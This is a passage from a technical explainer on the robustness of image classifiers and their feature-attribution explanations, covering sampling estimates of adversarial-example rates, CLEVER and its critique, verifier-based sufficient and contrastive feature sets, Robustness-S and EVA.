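Researchers have checked these estimates directly only for the less extreme probabilities. Webb and colleagues' estimates closely matched plain sampling down to about 3 in 10 million. Huang and colleagues used 100 million plain samples for one MNIST image and consider this accurate for probabilities around e⁻¹⁷ to e⁻¹⁸. At such rates, that many samples would contain only two to four failures, so this is a rough check at best. A figure like 2 × 10⁻³¹ is too small to check by counting, so it's safer to read it as "extremely rare"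 than as a measurement.

### Results for ordinary classifiers

Huang and colleagues' main results cover 100 images from each dataset. They set the radius of each neighbourhood by the distance between classes, using 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA, and sampled inputs uniformly within it. However, a table in the appendix to *SAFARI* gives the MNIST radius as 0.1, so it is not certain which radius they used for the MNIST results.

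Each reported figure is the average natural logarithm of a probability. For the ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, the averages are −24.28 for misclassification, −3.87 for a changed explanation and −31.47 for a preserved explanation. The table converts the averages for all three classifiers back into probabilities.

| Classifier trained on | Misclassified | Changed explanation | Preserved explanation |
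|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 35 billion) | 0.021 (1 in 48) | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ (1 in 46 trillion) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻³² |
| CelebA | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻³¹ |

On MNIST, random noise is hundreds of millions of times more likely to change the explanation than to change the class. Someone who relies on the explanation could therefore see it change in ordinary use, without any attacker, while the label stays right. On CelebA, however, noise is about 2,500 times more likely to change the class than the explanation, so explanations are not always more fragile than the classifications they explain.

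The ratio between the first and last columns also shows how often an adversarial example found by chance has nearly the same explanation map as the original input. This share is about 1 in 1,300 for the MNIST classifier and far smaller on the other two datasets.

These probabilities are geometric means, because they were calculated by exponentiating an average of logarithms. They describe a typical image and can be far below the ordinary average. Suppose one image in 100 had a misclassification probability of 1%. The ordinary average would then be at least 1 in 10,000, over 3 million times the figure for MNIST, while the geometric mean might barely change. Predicting the number of failures across many images requires the ordinary average, which a few fragile images can dominate.

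The floor also affects the geometric mean. Huang and colleagues stop at e⁻¹⁰⁰, and some of their averages for other training methods are exactly −100, so they apparently record an image with no detectable failure as −100. Webb and colleagues used a floor of e⁻²⁵⁰ in one experiment. If ten images in 100 had no adversarial examples, lowering the floor from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to e⁻²⁵⁰ would reduce the geometric mean by a factor of about 3 million without any change in the classifier.

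The averages also vary widely between experiments. On CIFAR-10, the average probability of a changed explanation was 45% over the ten images in the comparison of sample sizes, but about 8 in a billion over the 100 images here. The choice of images and explanation method can both contribute to such a gap.

### Which explanation methods are most robust

Huang and colleagues compared several feature attribution methods on 100 MNIST images. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were the most robust against changed explanations. DeepLIFT scores features by how far each neuron's activity departs from its activity on a reference input. The least robust methods were gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and guided backpropagation, which passes only the non-negative parts of the gradient back through the network.

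This is probably because the gradient at a single point can change sharply where the network's output curves. Integrated gradients smooth out these changes by averaging gradients along a path, and DeepLIFT's comparison with a reference has a similar effect. In the appendix to *SAFARI*, integrated gradients also did best on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where Grad-CAM was among the vulnerable methods.

The same smoothing is a drawback when the class changes, because an averaged map is more likely to stay the same. The methods differed little in how often they preserved an explanation, though layer-wise relevance propagation did slightly better than the rest on MNIST. This method passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed. No method was best against both kinds of failure.

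LIME and SHAP explanations were much less robust on MNIST. The geometric mean probability that a random perturbation changed the explanation was between 63% and 73%. Computing each explanation from 500 altered copies instead of 50 did not help much. Both methods first divide the image into about 40 segments, and small perturbations can move the segment boundaries.

These two methods are also slow to test. On one graphics processor, computing and comparing 1,000 explanations took 0.02 seconds for gradient × input on MNIST and 99 seconds for LIME. At LIME's speed, estimating a probability of one in a million with 250-step walks would take about 34 hours for one image.

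### Searching for the worst case

Huang and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search the same neighbourhoods for the worst input. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random inputs from the neighbourhood and gives each a fitness score. Inputs with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Each pair of parents exchanges half of its pixel values to produce two children, and the algorithm then alters some of the children's values at random, keeping the children within the neighbourhood. It repeats this process 500 times.

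The fitness score depends on which type of failure is sought. To find changed explanations, it rewards a large difference between the explanations and penalises any change of class. To find preserved explanations, it rewards inputs for being close to misclassification until more than half of the population is misclassified, and then rewards similar explanations. The method does not need gradients, so it also works for LIME and SHAP.

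The search found misclassified inputs for the ordinary MNIST classifier, even though its misclassification probability is about 3 in 100 billion. The wrong class led the right one by a wide margin, averaging 22.43 in raw score. The search also found correctly classified inputs whose explanations had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the original, and misclassified inputs whose explanations had an average correlation of 0.93. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, misclassified inputs with preserved explanations had average correlations of 0.85 and 0.86, although such inputs would occur by chance less than once in 10³⁰ tries.

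Max-sensitivity and local stability, the worst-case scores defined earlier, are also hard to estimate by plain sampling. With 500,000 samples each, the genetic algorithm found a max-sensitivity of 36.1 on MNIST, while plain sampling found 15.2. On CelebA, the genetic algorithm found 192.2 and plain sampling found 11.3. Published scores that rely on random sampling may therefore make explanations look much more stable than they are. The genetic algorithm's figures are also lower bounds, since it may not find the worst input.

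### Accidents and adversaries

If perturbations come from sensor noise, compression or dust on a lens, the probability of an adversarial example indicates how often to expect a failure, provided that the assumed distribution resembles the real noise. A manufacturer can weigh that rate against other risks. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose network will almost certainly never be perfectly robust. A worst-case test would fail it every time, whether failures were common or extremely rare.

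A low probability of adversarial examples near an input offers little reassurance against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. Webb and colleagues suggest that when an effective adversary chooses the input, the distance to the closest adversarial example may matter more than how common such examples are. Adversarial examples can even occupy a region with probability zero, such as a single point or a surface, which random sampling would never hit.

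The same distinction applies to explanations. A hospital that wants to know whether scanner noise will disturb its heat maps should estimate how likely the noise is to change an explanation. If a bank suspects an applicant of adjusting a form to get a loan while keeping the explanation unremarkable, it should search for the worst case it can find, where the decision changes but the explanation stays nearly the same.

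### CLEVER and the distance to the nearest adversarial example

Any successful attack puts an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the nearest one can't be further away than the one the attack found. A safety guarantee needs a lower limit instead. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates such a limit without running an attack. Suppose the classifier puts x in class k. For every other class j, take the gap between the two scores, g(x) = fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x), and divide it by the steepest slope of g in the neighbourhood:

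distance ≥ min over j of g(x) / max ‖∇g(x′)‖, taking the maximum over x′ in the neighbourhood

g can't fall faster than its steepest slope, so the distance to the nearest point where it reaches zero is at least the margin divided by that slope. How the slope is measured depends on the norm used for the perturbation. For L2 it is the length of the gradient, and for L∞ it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. In the earlier two-feature example, the margin is 0.3 and the gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, so the L∞ distance is 0.3/5 = 0.06, which is exactly the budget at which the class could change.

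Nobody knows the steepest slope for a real network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from samples. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points and record the steepest slope in each batch. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, can follow only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues fit one of these, the reverse Weibull, to the 500 maxima. It has an upper end-point, which they use as their estimate of the steepest slope in the neighbourhood.

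The scores were mostly below the distances at which attacks succeeded, as a lower limit should be. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the average L2 score with a randomly chosen target class was 0.466, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distance of 0.595. But for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, the score was higher than the distance at which that attack succeeded, so it was wrong as a lower limit. For a small CIFAR-10 network attacked towards the runner-up class, even the average score was too high, at 0.599 compared with an average attack distance of 0.262.

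Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argues that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. His counterexample rounds each pixel value up to the nearest of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, fragile network. The rounding barely changes the image, but it makes the output flat between levels, so the slope is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and rates it extremely robust, although it is as fragile as before.

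CLEVER officially applies only to functions with a limited slope, and rounding breaks this condition. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the slope finite, but the ramps can be so narrow that random points almost never land on one. Plain sampling has the same weakness, since the steepest slope may occupy a tiny part of the neighbourhood. Goodfellow adds that a computer's numerical rounding can flatten slopes in the same way without warning the user.

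Within the year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes an image. Such a designer can compute the slope as if the rounding step were not there. They tested this on a large image classifier with a randomly chosen target class. The average score was 0.356 without a rounding step, 0.262 with one and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look more robust. This answers the counterexample but not Goodfellow's concern about silent failures, because it doesn't help a user who is unaware of the flattening.

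They also proposed a second version of the score that combines the slope at x with the largest curvature nearby. It uses the earlier condition for how far a gradient explanation reaches, solved for the radius. This version also estimates the maximum curvature from random points, so it has the same weakness. CLEVER remains in use as a reference method, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents it as a way to estimate the steepest local slope. A high score does not certify robustness and is best treated as a reason to try a stronger attack.

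### How radius and distribution change the answer

The effect of the radius is easiest to see in the earlier linear classifier, which had 150,528 features, weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 1. The table gives its probability of misclassification when random noise moves every value up or down by the full budget, and when it moves every value by a random amount within the budget.

| Perturbation budget | Full budget, random direction | Random amount within the budget |
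|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 16/255 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 32/255 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 raises the first probability by a factor of more than 100 billion. At 16/255, switching from the first kind of noise to the second lowers the probability by a factor of more than 30 million. A probability therefore means very little unless the radius and noise distribution are reported with it.

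Neural networks show the same dependence on radius. Webb and colleagues found that the probability fell smoothly but steeply as they shrank the neighbourhood. They also tracked an MNIST classifier during training meant to protect it within a radius of 0.1. Its robustness improved within 0.2 but began to decline within 0.3 after about 20 passes through the data. The radius could therefore determine which of two versions of this classifier appears more robust.

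Uniform noise is mainly a convenience. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that camera noise can be stronger in the dark parts of an image and that motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. Since engineers rarely know the true distribution, they propose searching a whole set of distributions for the one under which the classifier does worst. They prove that

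worst-case robustness ≤ robustness under the least favourable distribution ≤ robustness under any one distribution in the set

If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on a single input, the first two quantities are equal, because the least favourable distribution puts all its weight on an adversarial example. The result is useful only if the set excludes such distributions. Wang and colleagues restrict it to mixtures of several bell-shaped distributions, which a small network can adapt to each image. On CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, this gave lower robustness than the usual noise distributions. The method is a sensible precaution for a safety case, but its search is approximate and may miss a worse distribution.

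Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the estimates easier to compare by introducing *PRBench*, the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness, with 229 trained models and several noise distributions. They note that newer estimators improve on Webb and colleagues' method by using the network's internal workings rather than only its inputs and outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same estimation problem for language models.

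### Staying close to real data

Random noise can also produce inputs that would never occur, such as a loan application whose monthly repayment doesn't match the loan. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, therefore draw neighbours that resemble the real data. They divide a set of real records into clusters of about ten and represent each cluster by its most central record. To perturb a record, they find its cluster, pick one of the nearest other central records at random, and move the original part of the way towards it:

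x′ = (1 − α)x + α · (chosen central record)

where α is a random fraction around a set average. For a column with categories, such as type of employment, they either keep the original entry or copy the one from the central record.

They illustrate the difference with the Swiss roll, an artificial dataset whose points lie on a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 pushes many points off the sheet. Their method keeps the points close to it, even when it moves them 30% of the way to another central record.

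Vascotto and colleagues measure robustness as the average Spearman correlation between an input's explanation and those of at least 100 neighbours. They argue that it should be higher for realistic neighbours than for random ones, because a network has learned about the region where real data lie and may behave erratically elsewhere. Realistic neighbours are the better test for accidental changes to a record, but a poor one for attacks, because an attacker can use inputs outside that region, where the tilted-boundary account suggests many adversarial examples lie. Vascotto and colleagues say they are testing non-adversarial changes, and they discard every neighbour whose class differs from the input's.

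Making a decision from an average also requires a threshold. Vascotto and colleagues found that 0.80 works well on most of their datasets. They classify a record as not robust if its explanation scores below this. If it scores higher, they predict its score from the scores of similar records and classify the record as uncertain if the prediction is below 0.80. This guards against relying on one good score in a region where explanations are generally unstable.

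Huang and colleagues made a similar judgement in setting thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. They compared several measures and chose Pearson correlation because it best matched the differences they could see between maps, while SSIM did worst. A stricter definition of a changed explanation, such as a correlation below 0.2, makes such changes rarer and their probability harder to estimate. Pearson correlation also barely changes when minor features are reordered, as in the earlier six-feature example, so this method can count an explanation as preserved even when the change matters to a user who relies on the top three features.

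## Can the class change while the features an explanation names stay fixed?

The class can change while the named features stay fixed, unless a proof rules this out for those features. The earlier classifier answers "yes" when 3a − 2b is positive. At (0.5, 0.6) the score is 0.3, and a counts for more than b, so a short explanation might name only a. If a stays at 0.5 and b rises by 0.2 to 0.8, the score becomes 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 and the class changes to "no".

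One can test an explanation that names only some features by holding those features fixed and looking for an adversarial example that changes only the others. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, imagine a model that diagnoses skin disease, with an explanation that names only the patient's lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias.

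### Sufficient and contrastive feature sets

A sufficient feature set is a smallest set of features which, held at their values, guarantees the class. For a set S, the condition is

h(x′) = h(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S

A contrastive feature set is a smallest set of features which, if allowed to vary, lets the class change. For a set C, the condition is

h(x′) ≠ h(x) for at least one input x′ that differs from x only on C

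"Smallest" means that no feature can be dropped from the set. Another set that meets the condition may still have fewer features.

Both conditions are very strict because they let the free features take any value. For the score 3a − 2b, a large enough b can outweigh any a, so the only sufficient set is {a, b}. Adding the limit ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε restricts both conditions to inputs near x, and the sets that satisfy them then depend on the perturbation budget ε. The table gives these sets for the input (0.5, 0.6) under the L∞ norm.

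| Perturbation budget | Contrastive sets | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | the empty set |
| 0.08 | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |
| 0.12 | {a} | {a} |
| 0.20 | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |

At 0.05 there are no adversarial examples, so no feature needs to stay fixed. At 0.08 an attacker has to move both features, so holding either one fixed prevents the class from changing. At 0.12 lowering a alone is enough to change the class, but raising b alone is not. At 0.20 either change alone is enough. An explanation that names only a therefore passes the test at 0.12 but fails it at 0.20, where an attacker can change the class by raising b.

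Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, remark that the number of sufficient sets never falls as the budget grows. The table gives a counterexample, with two sufficient sets at a budget of 0.08 and one at 0.12. Their proof supports the weaker claim that if the class can change at one budget while a given set of features stays fixed, it can also change at every larger budget.

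Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, analyze a classifier with features x₁ and x₂. When x₁ is at most 1, the classifier does not use x₂ and outputs class 1 if 0.93199x₁ − 0.64736 ≥ 0, or x₁ is at least about 0.6946. When x₁ is above 1, it outputs class 1 if x₁ > x₂. In all other cases it outputs class 0. Their example input, (0, 1), gets class 0.

With a budget of 0.5, x₁ can't exceed 0.5, so the class stays 0 whatever the value of x₂. There is no contrastive set, and the empty set is sufficient. With a budget of 0.7, x₁ can reach 0.7, where the score is about 0.005 and the class is 1. Changing x₂ alone has no effect while x₁ is 0. The set {x₁} is therefore both contrastive and sufficient, and it remains so at every larger budget. The change occurs at a budget of 0.6946, the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

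### Why every sufficient set must hit every contrastive set

In both examples, each sufficient set shares a feature with each contrastive set. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this always holds for a given input, norm and budget:

1. Suppose S guarantees the class but has no feature in common with some contrastive set C. Holding S fixed then leaves all of C free.
2. Because C is contrastive, some input in the neighbourhood differs from x only on C and has another class.
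3. That input agrees with x on S, so S does not guarantee the class after all.

Conversely, if S hits every contrastive set, then fixing the features in S keeps the class the same throughout the neighbourhood. If it did not, some input x′ in the neighbourhood would agree with x on S but have another class. The features on which x′ differs from x would then lie outside S, and changing them could change the class. Removing the unnecessary ones would leave a contrastive set that S does not hit, which contradicts the assumption. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the smallest sets that hit every contrastive set, and by the same reasoning the contrastive sets are the smallest that hit every sufficient set. The idea comes from a 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems.

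Adversarial examples therefore provide an easy way to check any explanation that is said to guarantee the class. The features that change in an adversarial example always include a contrastive set, so the explanation must name at least one of the changed features. A single adversarial example in which no named feature changes disproves the guarantee.

The duality also helps with listing the sets, because each set found narrows the search for the others. A complete list can show whether a sensitive feature, such as an applicant's age, matters within the budget, because a feature that belongs to no contrastive set belongs to no sufficient set either. But complete lists can be very long. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) stopped at 100 sets per image in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*.

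### How a verifier reaches an answer

Showing that a set of features is sufficient requires proof that no adversarial example exists among the remaining features, which a verifier can provide but an attack can't. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) describes the standard method, branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the region. If the bound is positive, the class can't change. If it is zero or negative, the bound may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately.

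For example, suppose the margin is u − v + 0.1, where u and v are internal values that both equal the same input feature, which can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The true margin is always 0.1. A simple bound treats u and v as independent and uses the worst value of each, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1 and so doesn't prove that the margin is positive. If the verifier splits the range into quarters, each 0.05 wide, the bound for each quarter is −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05, which completes the proof.

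When the input has many features, splitting on the network's ReLUs works better. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once the verifier has fixed which of the two happens at every ReLU, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit, and a query can end in a proof, an adversarial example or no answer.

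### Freeing one feature at a time

Given a verifier, a simple procedure finds a sufficient set:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, in addition to those already free, and ask the verifier whether the neighbourhood now contains an adversarial example.
3. If the verifier proves that it doesn't, leave the feature free. If it returns an adversarial example, fix the feature again.
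4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form a sufficient set.

No feature in the result can be dropped. Each one is there because freeing it produced an adversarial example, and that example would still exist at the end because the features that were free then are still free. In the example with x₁ and x₂ at a budget of 0.7, freeing x₁ produces an adversarial example, so x₁ is fixed again. Freeing x₂ doesn't, so x₂ stays free and the answer is {x₁}. To find a contrastive set, the procedure instead starts with every feature free and fixes one at a time for as long as an adversarial example remains.

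Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX, follows this procedure. In their example with nine features, features 1, 2 and 3 can vary together without changing the class. Freeing feature 4 as well produces an adversarial example, and so does freeing feature 5 instead, so both stay fixed. Of the remaining features, 6, 7 and 9 can also be freed, but 8 can't. The explanation is therefore {4, 5, 8}, and for each of these features the verifier has already found a nearby input with another class. VeriX presents these inputs as counterfactuals without extra computation.

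The order in which features are freed affects the explanation. In the table above, at a budget of 0.08, freeing a first leads to the explanation {b} and freeing b first leads to {a}, and both are correct. VeriX chooses the order by how sensitive the output is to each feature, which tends to give small explanations but doesn't guarantee the smallest.

On a handwritten 2, VeriX marked part of the black background as well as part of the white stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that the classifier also depends on those background pixels being black, because white pixels to the left or in the middle could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. A map of the most prominent strokes would leave those background pixels out.

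### How large a network the exact method can handle

Huang and Marques-Silva report that exact explanations without a distance limit were practical only for networks with about 20 ReLUs. With a limit, they could use an existing verifier on 45 networks from research on aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs and only five input features. Each explanation took five queries, each limited to 4,800 seconds. A distance limit of 0.1 took longer than one of 0.05 because the verifier had more space to search.

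Images are harder because the simple procedure needs one query per pixel, and a 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to image classifiers and to a network for taxiing aircraft. Three years later, De Palma and Urban still judged such explanations hard to compute except for networks with tens of ReLUs or inputs with few features.

Izza and Marques-Silva's 2024 algorithm looks for contrastive sets by testing blocks of pixels instead of single ones, and runs up to 30 queries at once. They tested it on MNIST digits and German traffic signs against a version that runs one query at a time, with a limit of four hours per image.

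| Network | Budget | Average set size (pixels) | Average time, 30 processes | Average time, one process | Unfinished, one process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small dense | 0.08 | 66 | 91 s | 75 s | 35% |
| MNIST, dense | 0.08 | 186 | 588 s | 611 s | 20% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | 933 s | – | 100% |
| Traffic signs, dense | 0.15 | 216 | 68 s | – | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | 18 s | – | 100% |

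The times for one process cover only the images it finished. On those images, using 30 processes seems to have saved little or no time, but the 30-process version finished every image.

The size of the sets is a more serious problem. On the convolutional MNIST network, the sets contained 572 of the 784 pixels on average, and no pixel in a set could be dropped. This fits the earlier account of adversarial examples as many small effects that add up, but a list of 572 pixels is too long for anyone to understand as a reason.

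Time limits make the sets larger still. When the verifier runs out of time on a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva keep that feature fixed, as if the verifier had found an adversarial example. The final set still guarantees the class, but it may include features that don't matter. De Palma and Urban instead put such features in a separate group, the unknowns, and let them vary in later queries. In their example with nine features, the older rule gives the explanation {6, 7, 9}, where 7 and 9 are included only because of timeouts. Under the new rule, only 7 is unknown. Letting it vary widens the verifier's search, which then finds adversarial examples for 8 and 9. The explanation grows to four features, but the user can see that three of them are known to affect the class and one is in doubt.

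They tested this with a perturbation budget of 0.25 on a convolutional MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, trained to make its robustness easier to prove. For one digit, the older rule marked a large part of the image, while the new rule marked a small group of pixels with a proven effect, which traced a plausible change into another digit. The network is hundreds of times larger than those used in 2023, but this is partly because the new definition requires less, since the verifier no longer has to reach a verdict on every pixel.

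### Measuring the distance instead of proving a guarantee

For larger networks, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance. Their measure, Robustness-S, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class and touches only the features in S:

Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖, over all δ with h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S

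Robustness-S should be low when S contains the features an explanation names and high when S contains the features it leaves out. In the two-feature example, moving a by 0.1 or b by 0.15 changes the class. If an explanation names a, Robustness-S is 0.1 for the named feature and 0.15 for the omitted one. Naming b swaps these values, which is worse on both measures.

Many other tests remove the named features, for example by painting them black, and measure how far the score falls. Hsieh and colleagues object that painting features black biases the test towards bright pixels. If the object is a black dog, painting it black changes nothing, so the score doesn't fall and the dog appears not to matter. Tests that use small perturbations don't need a replacement value such as black.

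Computing Robustness-S exactly is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with a projected gradient descent attack, resetting the change to zero outside S at every step. This gives only an upper bound on the true value, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. A weak attack on the unnamed features therefore makes an explanation look better than it is, since a high score is good there. A weak attack on the named features makes it look worse, since a low score is good there. A verifier could supply a lower bound, but Hsieh and colleagues found verifiers too slow and their bounds often too loose.

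An attribution gives every feature a score but no cutoff for which features count as named. Hsieh and colleagues therefore took the top K features as the named set, repeated the test for many values of K, and reported the area under the resulting curve. The results below use the L2 norm and are averages over 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Explanation method | Unnamed features perturbed (higher is better) | Named features perturbed (lower is better) |
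|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues' method | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Gradient | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| SHAP | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| Random ranking | 17.98 | 56.11 |

SHAP does only slightly better than a random ranking when the attack perturbs the unnamed features, and worse than random when it perturbs the named ones. The plain gradient does surprisingly well for a simple method. Hsieh and colleagues suggest this is because it needs no replacement value. Another likely reason is that the attack also follows gradients, so a gradient map shows roughly where the attack will be most effective.

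Their own method ranks first partly because it optimises these scores. It builds the named set step by step. At each step, it tries adding random groups of the remaining features, measures Robustness-S for each group, and estimates each feature's average contribution. It then adds the best features to the set. Testing features in groups matters because two features can each look irrelevant alone and still change the class together.

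The method had mixed results on a removal test that it wasn't built for. It did best on ImageNet when only the top features were present, but SHAP did better when they were missing. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's lead there comes from pixels that are easy to exploit but mean nothing to people.

The measure can also be used for narrower questions, such as why a digit is classified as a 7 and not a 9, by counting only perturbations that change the class to 9. For one handwritten 7, the explanation against 9 marked the upper left, where extra ink would close the loop, and the explanation against 2 marked the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete a 2.

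### EVA: a proved bound in place of the attack

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me!*, replace the attack with a verifier's bounds, in a method called EVA. It starts from the adversarial overlap, the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the original class k within the neighbourhood:

AO = max [fⱼ(x′) − fₖ(x′)], over all x′ in the neighbourhood and all classes j other than k

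The verifier computes an upper bound on this number by subtracting the lowest possible score of class k from the highest possible score of any other class. If the bound is below zero, the neighbourhood contains no adversarial examples. The importance of a group of features is how much the bound drops when those features are held fixed.

In the two-feature example with a budget of 0.08, the overlap is 5 × 0.08 − 0.3 = 0.1, so an adversarial example exists. Holding a fixed lowers the overlap to 2 × 0.08 − 0.3 = −0.14, a drop of 0.24. Holding b fixed lowers it to −0.06, a drop of 0.16, so EVA ranks a above b. Both values are negative, which proves that holding either feature fixed guarantees the class, as in the earlier table.

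EVA is much faster than Hsieh and colleagues' method, which needs more than 50,000 attacks for some explanations. Fel and colleagues timed both methods on batches of 500 explanations for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and batches of 100 for ImageNet. They also scored both by Robustness-S, perturbing the named features.

| Dataset | Time, EVA | Time, Hsieh and colleagues | Robustness-S, EVA | Robustness-S, Hsieh and colleagues |
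|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.3 s | 335 s | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 s | 4,618 s | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 6,454 s | 18,005 s | 0.758 | 0.612 |

Lower scores are better here, so EVA does worse on all three datasets. Fel and colleagues point out that the score uses the same attack that Hsieh and colleagues' method optimises against, which favours that method.

EVA's verifier proves that the overlap can't exceed its bound, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the importance score, which is the difference between two such bounds. If one bound is looser than the other, the score can misstate the true importance and even reverse the ranking. Fel and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since explanations on MNIST scored better on every test when they used the tightest bounds. They also used a budget of 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that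 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so these explanations cover much more than imperceptible changes.

The guarantee doesn't hold on ImageNet because the verifier can't handle the full network. Fel and colleagues instead draw random perturbations, record the range of activity in a late layer, and apply the verifier only from that layer onwards. Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the true range is wider than the recorded one, and an adversarial example can lie outside it.

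### Allowing a few exceptions

Exact sufficient sets are often too large to read because a single exception is enough to force another feature into the set. A δ-relevant set tolerates some exceptions. It is a set S for which

Pr[h(x′) = h(x), given that x′ agrees with x on S] ≥ δ

With δ = 1, this is the condition for a sufficient set. With δ = 0.95, up to 5% of the inputs that share the named features may get another class. The probability is usually taken over every value the free features can have, whereas the earlier estimates of the frequency of adversarial examples cover only the neighbourhood and hold no features fixed.

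*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) explains why relevant sets are hard to find. Checking whether even one set qualifies is about as hard as counting all the inputs that get a given class. Naming more features can also make an explanation worse. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features, a and b, and outputs class 1 unless a = 1 and b = 0. The input is a = 1, b = 1. With nothing fixed, three of the four possible inputs get class 1, so the probability of class 1 is 0.75. With a fixed at 1, only one of the two remaining inputs does, and the probability falls to 0.5. Freeing one feature at a time therefore no longer works, because that method relies on added features never making a set worse.

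Izza and colleagues avoid this by limiting the share of all inputs that both agree with x on S and get another class:

Pr[h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ agrees with x on S] ≤ δ

Here δ is the tolerance for exceptions, so it should be small. Fixing more features can only lower this probability. For decision trees, an algorithm can therefore find a set from which no feature can be dropped in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

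But the new condition can be too easy to meet. If an explanation names five yes-or-no features, only 1 in 32 inputs, or about 3%, agree with x on all of them. Any five features therefore meet the condition with a tolerance of 5%, even if almost every input that shares them gets another class. The guarantee means very little unless the tolerance shrinks as the explanation names more features.

Sampling is more practical for neural networks. An engineer can hold the named features fixed, draw the others at random and count how often the class stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent draws are enough to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Like the earlier sampling estimates, this one covers accidental changes under the chosen distribution but not deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs to find only one set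 of values that changes the class.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

VeriX presents the verifier's adversarial examples to users as counterfactual explanations. It can do this because both come from a search for an input x′ close to x with h(x′) ≠ h(x). They differ in what people require of them.

An adversarial example is meant to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be classified correctly. If an applicant with £2,000 more income would be a better risk, the bank is right to approve the loan. A counterfactual can also start from a wrong decision, and VeriX explains both correct and incorrect classifications.

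Attackers and applicants also want changes of different sizes. An attacker wants a change small enough to go unnoticed, while an applicant wants one that is achievable and makes sense as a reason. If the nearest approved application had an income £3 higher, reporting that difference would describe the classifier accurately but would be poor advice, since the next rounding of the figures could erase the difference. It would also suggest that the application is right at the decision boundary.

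For an ordinary image classifier, the closest input that gets a different class tends to look like the original plus faint static. Such an input shows that the classifier is fragile but gives no reason that a person could recognise. De Palma and Urban's pixels showed a believable change from one digit to another because they used a much larger perturbation budget and a network trained for robustness. How meaningful a counterfactual looks therefore depends on both the classifier and the explanation method.

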